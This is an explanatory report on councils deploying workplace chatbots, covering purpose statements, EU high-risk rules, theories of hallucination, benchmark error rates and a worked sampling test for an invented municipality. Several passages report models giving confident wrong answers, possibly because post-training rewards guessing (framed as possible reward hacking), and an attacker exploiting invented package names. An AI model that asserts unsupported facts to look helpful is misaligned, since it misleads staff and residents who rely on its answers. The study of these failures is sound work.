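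Arnhem's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, covers the fuller product, which can draw on an employee's own emails and files. Its stated purpose is to support employees in their daily work, for example by writing texts, drafting emails and preparing for meetings. These examples are more concrete, but "daily work" covers whatever an employee's job involves. Arnhem classes its system as "impactful", while Apeldoorn puts its simpler one under "other algorithms". When Arnhem last updated the entry, in November 2025, it was already using Copilot while its data protection and human rights assessments were still in progress.

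The Dutch probation service is much stricter. Its Algorithm Register entry, *M365 Copilot Chat*, limits the chatbot to creating texts that "are not about people and companies". A manager can check a text against this rule by reading it, and can also see from the rule where misuse is likely, since probation officers spend much of their time writing about people. Staff must also pass a course before using the chatbot, and it may not search the web.

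The probation service's entry links to SLM's data protection assessment, which covers Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft sells other products under the Copilot name, and the assessment may not hold for them. A purpose statement should therefore name the exact product and the functions that are switched on.

Leaving a tool's purpose open affects how its performance is measured. Because two users may disagree about how useful an answer is, Microsoft's transparency note broadly takes performance to mean that the application "performs as users expect". This standard is reasonable for a tool that suggests slide titles but poor for one that answers legal questions. A user who expects a thirty-day limit and reads "thirty days" will be satisfied even if the limit is fourteen.

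None of the three entries reports what employees ask the chatbot. Apeldoorn chose a product it already had under contract partly to reduce "shadow IT" (software that staff use without approval), so it evidently expected people to use chatbots whatever the policy was. Microsoft's usage report for administrators covers adoption, retention and engagement. Those figures can show that the benefits team uses Copilot every day, but not whether the team uses it to draft newsletters or to decide claims. To find out how far use has strayed from the stated purpose, a deployer would have to read a sample of prompts, within privacy rules and with the staff's knowledge, or at least ask people in a pilot what they used the chatbot for.

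### Do exclusions only shift the blame?

A sceptic could say that stating what the chatbot is for is just paperwork. The provider excludes risky uses in its terms, the council copies the exclusion into a staff policy, and staff go on doing what is convenient. When something goes wrong, the provider and the council each point to their own document, and the blame falls on an employee who had sixty letters to finish.

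Much of this argument is right. A provider that writes an exclusion benefits from the exception to the duty to help new providers, whether or not anyone obeys the exclusion. Under Apeldoorn's entry, the employee always has final responsibility for the content and use of the output. The lawyer in the State Farm case wrongly believed that her tool checked citations, and one more clause making her responsible for them would not have helped her.

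But an exclusion can do more than move liability if somebody acts on it. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reads the Commission's draft as denying protection to contractual exclusions that lack "coherent operational substance". The draft's section on elections suggests what that substance might be. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* explains that the section does not cover general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against influencing elections, such as a chatbot that clearly declines to do so. In that example the provider has changed what the product does, so the exclusion no longer depends on users reading the terms.

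A council can apply the same standard to its own policy by asking what it has changed to make the excluded use less likely or easier to notice. It might remove the chatbot from the software caseworkers use to process claims, or give them a quicker way to reach the legal team. If it has changed nothing and knows that caseworkers are short of time, the excluded use is foreseeable misuse, and the council should assess it as though it will happen.

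### A purpose statement for Veldhaven

Veldhaven is an invented municipality with 600 office employees, 20 of whom handle benefit claims. It wants to give all 600 a general-purpose chatbot and expects them to use it to produce about 3,000 drafts and 500 meeting summaries a month. The head of benefits has also proposed that her team use it for advice on residents' claims, which she expects would add 400 questions a month. The council has not decided on her proposal.

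Its first attempt at a purpose statement read "to support employees in their daily work". The second is longer:

> Employees may use the chatbot, through their work accounts, to draft or reword letters, notes and web pages, and to summarise internal meetings they attended. Residents have no access to it, and employees check its answers before passing them on to residents. Employees may not use it for work on a resident's benefit claim, including questions about the rules, summaries of interviews or medical reports, and letters that announce or explain a decision. The head of benefits has proposed allowing some of this work, but all of it is prohibited until the council decides. The employee who sends, files or publishes a text that the chatbot helped to write is responsible for its content and records her name with it. Her manager is responsible for giving her enough time to check it.

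The sentence about passing on answers is needed because the chatbot's mistakes can reach the public even if only staff use it. A busy receptionist may well type in a resident's question and read out the reply. Drafts can also reach the public. If an employee asks for a web page about parking fines and the chatbot gives the wrong deadline, every resident who reads the page gets the wrong date. Permitted uses therefore still need testing.

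A chatbot that rewords a letter refusing benefits may change the reason for the refusal, even though the task might look like ordinary drafting. The lawyers who asked for help with formatting found that the chatbot had changed the content of their briefs. The statement allows summaries only of internal meetings, because a caseworker's interview with a claimant is also a meeting.

The clause about managers addresses part of the sceptic's complaint. Naming one person for each output prevents what happened in the Pennsylvania case, where each lawyer could assume that another had read the citations. But if that person has only four minutes per letter, naming her mainly gives the council someone to blame for mistakes.

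The proposal from the benefits team is too broad to approve or reject as it stands. The European Commission draws distinctions in its draft between tasks that may feel much the same to a caseworker:

| What the chatbot does in a benefit case | Treatment in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Answers legal questions about a particular person's claim | High-risk |
| Supplies an existing fact, such as the applicant's age | Exempt, if the caseworker must review the information |
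| Summarises medical reports | Exempt, if the caseworker must also review the relevant information in the reports |
| Summarises a conversation with the applicant | Exempt, if the caseworker was present and can check the summary |
| Translates the application | Exempt |

The exemptions are for narrow or preparatory tasks, and none applies if the system profiles people. Human sign-off does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. In the first row, the caseworker remains responsible for the final decision, but the use is still high-risk because the chatbot's answers influence her decision. Veldhaven's rule that a named employee is responsible for each output is worth having, but it would not change the legal position of the benefits proposal.

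The head of benefits should therefore split her proposal by task and by benefit, so that the council can test and decide on each part. Unlike "Help with claims", a task such as "List the documents missing from this application for income support" is specific enough for someone to count the wrong answers.

She should also include tasks that the law regulates less strictly. The draft guidelines do not count tax remission as a benefit for this purpose, so a chatbot that advised caseworkers on who can have a local tax bill cancelled would fall outside that high-risk category. Its mistakes could still leave residents paying bills that should have been cancelled.

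## Why chatbots state falsehoods

Splitting Veldhaven's benefits proposal into separate tasks is worthwhile only if the chatbot is more likely to be wrong about some things than others. The most developed theory of hallucination predicts that it will be. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pre-training leaves a model prone to false statements about certain kinds of fact, and that the problem persists after later training because the usual tests reward guessing.

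### Writing true statements and recognising them

The argument starts with an imaginary test. Someone draws up a list of plausible statements, half of them valid ones from the same source as the training data and half errors picked at random. The task is to mark each statement as valid or invalid. A language model can do the marking because it assigns a probability to every piece of text: a statement counts as valid if its probability is above a cut-off and as invalid otherwise. The theorem links the model's mistakes in marking to its mistakes in writing:

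err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the list that the model marks wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible but erroneous ones. There are usually far more ways to be wrong than to be right, so |V|/|E| is small. The cut-off is 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the cut-off and the total probability that those texts have in the source of the training data.

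If the last two terms are negligible, a model that would mark 10% of the list wrongly will make errors in at least 20% of what it writes.

The factor of two comes from comparing how often the model writes an error with how often that error appears on the list. The model marks a false statement as valid only if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will write it at least that often. Errors make up only half the list, so the same statement has a probability of half of 1/|E| there. True statements that the model marks as invalid lead to errors less directly. A calibrated model gives the texts below the cut-off about as much total probability as they have in the source. The few true ones among them account for only a little of it, because each has such a low probability, and the rest goes to false ones.

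Birthdays the model has never seen provide a check on the formula. Each person has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is about 0.5%. With no information, the model would misclassify half the list. If it always names a date and δ is zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 50% − 0.5%, or 99.5%. Random guesses would be wrong 99.7% of the time, just above that minimum.

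The result depends on δ being small. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance, and δ measures how far a model departs from a weak version of that standard. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise the developer could improve the model's predictions by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error, but it predicts ordinary text so badly that δ is large.

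The theorem is useful because researchers already know much about why classifiers fail. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns. They can miscount letters because they process text in chunks. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3, which splits "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K, counted two or three Ds in the word instead of one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. A better model cannot fix errors about birthdays this way, because no pattern connects a person's name to a date.

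### Facts that appear only once

The rule that a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth appear only once in its training data relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a large collection concern people whose birthdays appear there only once, about a fifth of the next batch of mentions will probably concern people whose birthdays have not appeared at all. Training gave the model no information about those dates. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues point out that the correct dates could be drawn at random after training without changing the model, so it has no way to favour the right date over the 364 wrong ones.

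A large number of facts that appear only once in the training data suggests that many similar facts are missing from it altogether. The proof holds even if the model has memorised every fact that appears once. In practice, the model may not have retained those facts, so it is probably at risk of getting them wrong too.

In full, the bound is:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the training data, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The bound holds with 99% probability. The third term matters more than the popular version of the rule suggests. With sr at 20%, 364 wrong dates per question and a perfectly calibrated model, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues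 also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above sr, so with enough data the bound is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the correct answer to each question is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as they occur in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. It would fail for Veldhaven, because employees will ask about the company far more often than the internet mentions it.

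The singleton argument began with Kalai and Vempala (2024). *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* used the example of what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, and noted that the argument does not explain invented references, one of the most notorious errors. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as catalogues, CVs and other people's bibliographies, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. The later paper suggests that the cause is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Published court decisions probably also appear in many places, so the singleton argument is a poor explanation for the invented cases that embarrassed so many lawyers.

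In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether models hallucinate more when more of their training facts appear only once. They controlled how often each fact appeared and trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts at a time. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and again found more hallucinations when more facts appeared only once.

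Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut one model's hallucinations by about 40%. The repetition also made the model overconfident about some facts, which worsened its calibration, as the theory requires. In GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, repetition helped only early in training and cut hallucinations by 8–10%. The models were small and learned artificial facts, and the paper's listed reviewers appear to be Kalai and Vempala themselves, so an independent test on a large model would be valuable.

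### Why the guessing continues

Finished chatbots still hallucinate, even though developers can train a model to say that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of the tests that developers compete on. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

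Ranking models by accuracy alone can be misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the questions.

The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Let t be the confidence that the examiner wants before anyone answers. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. Someone whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

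p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the preprint misprints it as 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it pays to give it. At 70% it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it is better to abstain.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A wrong guess about an acronym is much less harmful than one about how many people a lift can carry. The *Nature* version of the paper therefore proposes "open-rubric" evaluations, which state the scoring rule in the question itself, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

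Kalai and colleagues ran four models on SimpleQA with and without a safeguard to see whether this would change what developers have reason to adopt. With the safeguard, each model answered every question twice and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it said it did not know. Each cell below gives the average score per question without the safeguard, then with it.

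| Model | Rule not stated, errors cost 0 | Rule not stated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

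The safeguard lowers ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model. But it also cut the share of wrong answers (the first column minus the second) from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that removed about two-thirds of those two models' errors. When the rule was stated, the safeguard helped every model at every penalty.

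Part of that result is built into the design. When the question stated that errors carried no penalty, the researchers replaced the safeguard with one that chose the better of the two answers and never abstained, so accuracy unsurprisingly did not fall. The results with larger penalties are more worrying for a deployer. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They mostly abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

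The experiment shows that current scoring discourages a useful safeguard, but not that better scoring would produce more reliable chatbots, because no model was trained under the new rules. OpenAI acknowledges in its web article on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers choose how to train their models, and the example of GPT-5-mini suggests that they will sometimes accept a lower accuracy score to reduce errors.

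### What the theory leaves open

The bounds apply to base models, which have been through pre-training only. Post-training can make a model less calibrated, and once δ is large the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala warned in 2024 against taking their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. The preprint's counterexample is a program that answers using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates.

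*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), however, argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data make some hallucination unavoidable, and that scoring incentives then amplify it. OpenAI replies that a model can always abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are closer than they sound, because abstaining makes a chatbot less useful. A chatbot that answered only when it was certain would avoid errors, but Veldhaven's employees might stop using it.

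Retrieval changes which errors remain. According to Kalai and Vempala, there is no statistical reason for a model to contradict a text it has been given, because someone could compare the answer with the text and discard any mismatch. If the current by-law is in the chatbot's input, the singleton argument no longer applies to its deadline. The chatbot can still misread the by-law or repeat an outdated one. If the search finds nothing useful, the incentive to guess is unchanged.

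Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. The 2024 version treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which would leave a model almost no chance of discovering anything, but in science some unseen statements are much more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct discoveries. Their theory keeps the link to hallucination, however, because if half the plausible candidates are true, a model should produce about one false statement for every discovery.

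Local rules are probably easier to predict than birthdays but harder than chemistry, since a chatbot that has never seen Veldhaven's deadline for contesting a fine could often infer it correctly from other towns' deadlines.

### Inability or incentive?

Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and rewards for guessing, but their analysis does not measure how much each contributes. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate them by putting 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, taken from before and after successive stages of post-training. Some questions concerned well-known works, some concerned obscure ones, and others had no correct citation.

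On the obscure works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Explicitly asking for citations raised the rate from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models. This fits the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well supported, and it complicates the usual view that post-training is the stage that removes hallucinations.

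However, base models hardly cite anything. One gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the finished version, so the low rates partly reflect a failure to do what the prompt asked. Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting any data, that fabrication would rise most steeply for the obscure works, but it did not. Models that have simply learned to follow instructions might produce the same results. His verdict on whether the reward is the cause is "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

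*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before a model answered each question, the study compared its score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin an admission of ignorance. In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the first score minus the second was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. The models therefore contained information about which questions they could not answer, yet their scores still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

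The researchers traced this to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of the components they examined. A model processes text in a sequence of layers. Components that promote answering tend to act in the earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Strengthening the components that promote answering almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but strengthening those that promote abstaining, even a thousandfold, did not eliminate unsupported answers.

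Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination of this kind is a failure of control, because the warning is present but does not determine the output. They trained a small separate program to read the relevant components and decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the model's own scores, and it cut unnecessary abstentions from 32% to about 13%. Earlier studies they cite found a related fault, in which the parts of a model that recognise names misfire and the model then hallucinates.

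This work is compatible with the incentive theory, since training that rewards answers could well produce strong components for answering and weak ones for abstaining, but it does not show that they arose this way. It also covers only questions that had no answer or whose supporting text was missing, not wrong answers to answerable questions. In a council, the closest case to the questions tested is a search that returns the wrong leaflet. The main tests used models far smaller than the leading chatbots, and a deployer who buys access to a closed model cannot inspect its components.

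### Where a deployer should expect errors

Although the causes are disputed, the theory predicts that errors should be most common in details that are both rare and arbitrary, such as local rules, names, dates, fees and reference numbers. Kalai and colleagues mention the notes of town meetings as a likely source of facts that appear only once. The national rules on income support are on hundreds of websites, but the conditions of Veldhaven's hardship fund may be in only one set of council minutes. Outsiders cannot count how often a fact appears in undisclosed training data, but an employee can make a fair guess by considering how many websites are likely to publish it.

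A model can still get a fact wrong when the subject appears often in its training data. If a benefit rate changes every January, the data may contain ten years of old figures that the model could give instead of the current one. The invented court cases show that models can fail on well-documented subjects too.

The prediction also applies to tasks that look harmless. A letter about a parking fine may contain a deadline, a fee, an article number, an office address and the name of an official. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 23% of such letters will contain at least one error. The wording will usually still be excellent, because the model has learned patterns of grammar and tone from millions of examples. An employee with four minutes to check the letter should use them to compare those five details with the town's own records.

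## Measuring how often the answers are wrong

How carefully an employee needs to check a letter depends on how often the chatbot gets such letters wrong. Published error rates differ enormously, even for closely related models. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can hallucinate at a rate of only about 1% on LongFact, an older test whose topics are well documented on the web. On their own test, which demands citations on specialised subjects, the rate for GPT-5-thinking was 64.8%. Both figures can be correct, because the two tests ask different questions and define an error differently. Tests can also divide the number of errors by different totals.

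### Three denominators

A tester can divide the number of wrong answers a model gives by the number of questions asked, the number it attempted, or the number it failed to answer correctly.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, calculates its hallucination rate from the questions the model failed to answer correctly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues wanted the test to penalise wrong guesses but not abstentions (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Models answer from memory, without tools such as web search. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

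Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. This rate measures how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. The page also reports accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) and a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect).

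Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, has the highest net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. It must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. The table compares it with an invented model that knows little and usually declines to answer.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, per 100 questions | 79 | 10 |
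| Incorrect | 12 | 5 |
| Declined or partial | 9 | 85 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 13% | 33% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 57% | 6% |

The third row of percentages counts as the hallucination rate on this benchmark. By that measure the invented model looks about ten times better than Fable, yet a third of the answers it gives are wrong. (The published scores are rounded, so Fable's 57% could really be anything from about 51% to 63%. Its 13% treats partial answers as not attempted.)

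The best denominator depends on who is using the error rate. A council that wants to know how many errors to expect from 3,000 requests a month should use all questions. An employee judging an answer she has already received should use only attempted questions. The remaining denominator suits someone choosing a model for its willingness to admit ignorance, but the resulting rate is easy to mistake for the chance that an answer is wrong.

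The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable learned the correct answers to five of the nine questions that it had declined or half answered, it would still give 12 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75%. Claude Opus 5's rate seems to have risen for a worse reason. The Decoder reports that it scored seven points higher on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when it was uncertain.

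Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the current version of the benchmark, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. On an earlier version, Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the lowest, at 1%. Models of that size cannot store many facts, so they probably did well by declining to answer nearly every question. A 4% rate from a large model may be much more valuable, but the rate alone does not distinguish such a model from a small one that rarely answers.

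Models with different error rates can also get the same net score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the earlier version. A model could get that score by answering 44% of the questions correctly and declining the rest, or by answering 72% correctly and 28% wrongly. A deployer should ask for the separate counts of correct, wrong and declined answers, which are enough to calculate the other scores.

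### Counting claims instead of answers

AA-Omniscience consists of short questions, but each letter a council's chatbot writes contains many statements. Fan and colleagues tested longer answers. They wrote 950 starting questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second language model, playing the user, generated two follow-up questions in each conversation. The chatbot had to cite a source for every factual claim.

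For each of the first three subjects, the researchers used 100 starting questions and sampled up to five claims from every answer, with a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject. An automated judge then searched the web and checked whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination, even if it was true but had an unsuitable citation. For programming, the judge marked whole answers and failed any that contained even one invented function. The figures are percentages.

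| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search helped a great deal on research and medicine but did not help GPT-5.2-thinking on law. It mainly removed false references. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2-thinking's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. Misreported content was harder to remove, and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims still contained something the source did not support. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search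 results.

Errors also became more frequent as conversations went on, at least where the model had to cite sources. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, apparently because the model was building on its own mistakes. In programming the error rate fell, since users' requests tended to narrow from building something to fixing one function. A test that stops after the first answer could therefore underestimate how often a chatbot is wrong when staff use it to revise the same letter five times.

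A model's rate also depends on its settings. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Any published rate should come with the model's exact name, the reasoning setting and whether the model could search.

The questions are demanding, and the models date from late 2025. Newer and larger models within a family usually did better, so today's leading models would probably have lower rates. The averages are also a little odd, because they combine three rates measured per claim with one measured per answer.

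Converting an error rate per claim into an error rate per answer requires knowing how the errors cluster. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 letters with ten factual claims in each, and 5% of the claims, or 50, are false. The share of letters containing an error could be as low as 5%, if the false claims are all in five letters, or as high as 50%, if each is in a different letter. A provider could advertise "95% factual accuracy" in either case.

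### Invented software packages

Programming offers an unusually clear test of hallucination, because a computer can check whether something a chatbot names exists. Programmers build on packages, ready-made software that they download by name from a public registry. Chatbots sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can then register the invented name and upload malware under it, which the next person who follows the advice will download.

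In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave nearly 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models in April 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented package.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was the worst of the five by the first measure, at 5.02%, and the best by the second, at 2.15%. For 31.5% of the prompts, it declined or returned no usable code, and a response without code cannot contain an invented package. Without those responses, its rate is about 3.1%, which puts it third. Its rank therefore depends on which of three reasonable denominators is used. A buyer who wanted working code would also care about the 31.5%, which cannot be seen from any of the three rates.

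Churilov reused the prompts from a 2024 study, which found average rates per mention of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model he tested, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others, at 4.8%. The lowest rate for any model hardly changed, from 3.59% in the 2024 study to 3.63% in his. That is disappointing after two years, although he included two small, cheap models and ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money.

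When the prompts came from real questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, 2.3% to 3.1% of mentions were invented, compared with 4.8% to 5.4% when a language model had written the prompts. A council that has a chatbot write its test questions may therefore get a rate that is higher or lower than the rate for its own staff's questions.

### What developers publish

A system card is a document in which developers describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview measures several kinds of hallucination separately: factual errors, errors in languages other than English, acceptance of false premises, and errors about the material in the input. These separate results are more useful than one overall figure. A council that writes to residents in Dutch or Polish should look for the multilingual results, especially since Artificial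 Analysis tests mainly in English.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports cases in which the model confidently gave answers it was unsure of. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without access to sources, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, resulting in a slightly lower net score.

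Whether that makes it a worse model depends on how it is used. Suppose the old version gets 70 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and the new one gets 75 right and 16 wrong. The net score (right minus wrong) falls only from 60 to 59. Someone who checks every answer gains five correct ones and loses a little time on the extra errors. But if the answers are read out over the telephone unchecked, 60% more callers are misinformed.

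Developers choose their own test questions and have an interest in the results, so a system card is best for comparing a model with its predecessor on the same test. Veldhaven cannot get an error rate for letters about parking permits from a system card, so the council has to mark some of those letters to measure it.

### Two hundred drafts in Veldhaven

A policy officer at Veldhaven lists the letters, notes and web pages that the council produced in the past three months, leaves out everything about benefit claims, and uses a spreadsheet to pick 200 at random. She asks whoever wrote each one what request they would have typed into the chatbot, and removes any residents' names. If she had asked colleagues to suggest questions instead, they would probably have sent her their strangest cases. But the three-month period may miss the season when tax bills go out.

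She enters the requests into the same product that staff will use, with the same settings and access to documents, and saves each draft with the date and model version. Meeting summaries need a separate test, because a chatbot that gets fees wrong may still summarise a transcript well.

Before anyone reads a draft, the council has to decide what counts as an error. Veldhaven counts a false statement if someone who relied on it could lose money, time or a right, or if the council would have to send a correction. Under this rule, a wrong deadline is an error, but a wrong first name for the alderman who opened the car park is not. One such error fails a draft, however good the rest is. Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule in its version of a legal benchmark, where work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion.

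Before the markers see the drafts, the officer also writes down the correct deadline, fee and legal basis for each request, taken from the current by-laws. Otherwise the markers might accept a wrong deadline, such as "thirty days", because it is stated confidently and sounds familiar.

Two employees who know the rules then mark all 200 drafts without consulting each other. One finds nine wrong drafts and the other finds eight, with seven drafts on both lists. They agree on 197 of the 200, or 98.5%, but this is weak evidence that they mark reliably. When errors are rare, two people who each failed 5% of the drafts at random would still agree about 90% of the time. Their agreement on the failed drafts is more informative: both failed seven of the ten drafts that either of them failed. After discussing the other three, they decide that all ten contain an error that matters.

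Marking like this takes time. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two postgraduate students took around ten hours to check about 120 claims in ten research answers, and they agreed on 92.5% of their judgements about content. Letters about parking are easier to check than research papers, but at ten minutes a draft, each of Veldhaven's markers would still need about 33 hours.

In the final count, 184 of the 200 drafts were correct, ten were wrong, and six had a blank or a request for missing information. The error rate is 10/200, or 5%. With other denominators, it is 5.2% of the 194 completed drafts or 62.5% of the 16 drafts that were not correct.

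The 5% is more informative if the council knows how often its employees make mistakes without the chatbot. The same two people could mark 200 letters that employees wrote themselves, mixed with the chatbot's drafts so that the markers do not know which is which. If 4% of the employees' letters also contain an error that matters, the chatbot is a much smaller problem than if almost none do.

### The margin of error

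A different random selection of 200 drafts might have contained six wrong ones, or fifteen. The Wilson interval, which Churilov also uses, gives a range of error rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

- p is the error rate in the sample, here 0.05.
- n is the number of drafts, here 200.
- z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The interval is 5.8% plus or minus 3.1 percentage points, or about 2.7% to 9.0%. If the council repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. Veldhaven expects 3,000 drafts each month, so about 150 would have an error that matters, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 270.

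The interval extends further above 5% than below it because an error rate cannot fall below zero. The simpler formula in many textbooks does not account for this. If a test finds no errors, that formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as though the chatbot could never be wrong.

A perfect result is quite weak evidence. Suppose the markers check 300 meeting summaries and find nothing wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the council cannot rule out a rate of about 1%. The usual shortcut for finding this upper limit is to divide three by the number of answers checked. The two-sided Wilson interval gives a slightly more cautious limit of 1.3%. At 500 summaries a month, a 1% error rate would produce about five bad ones.

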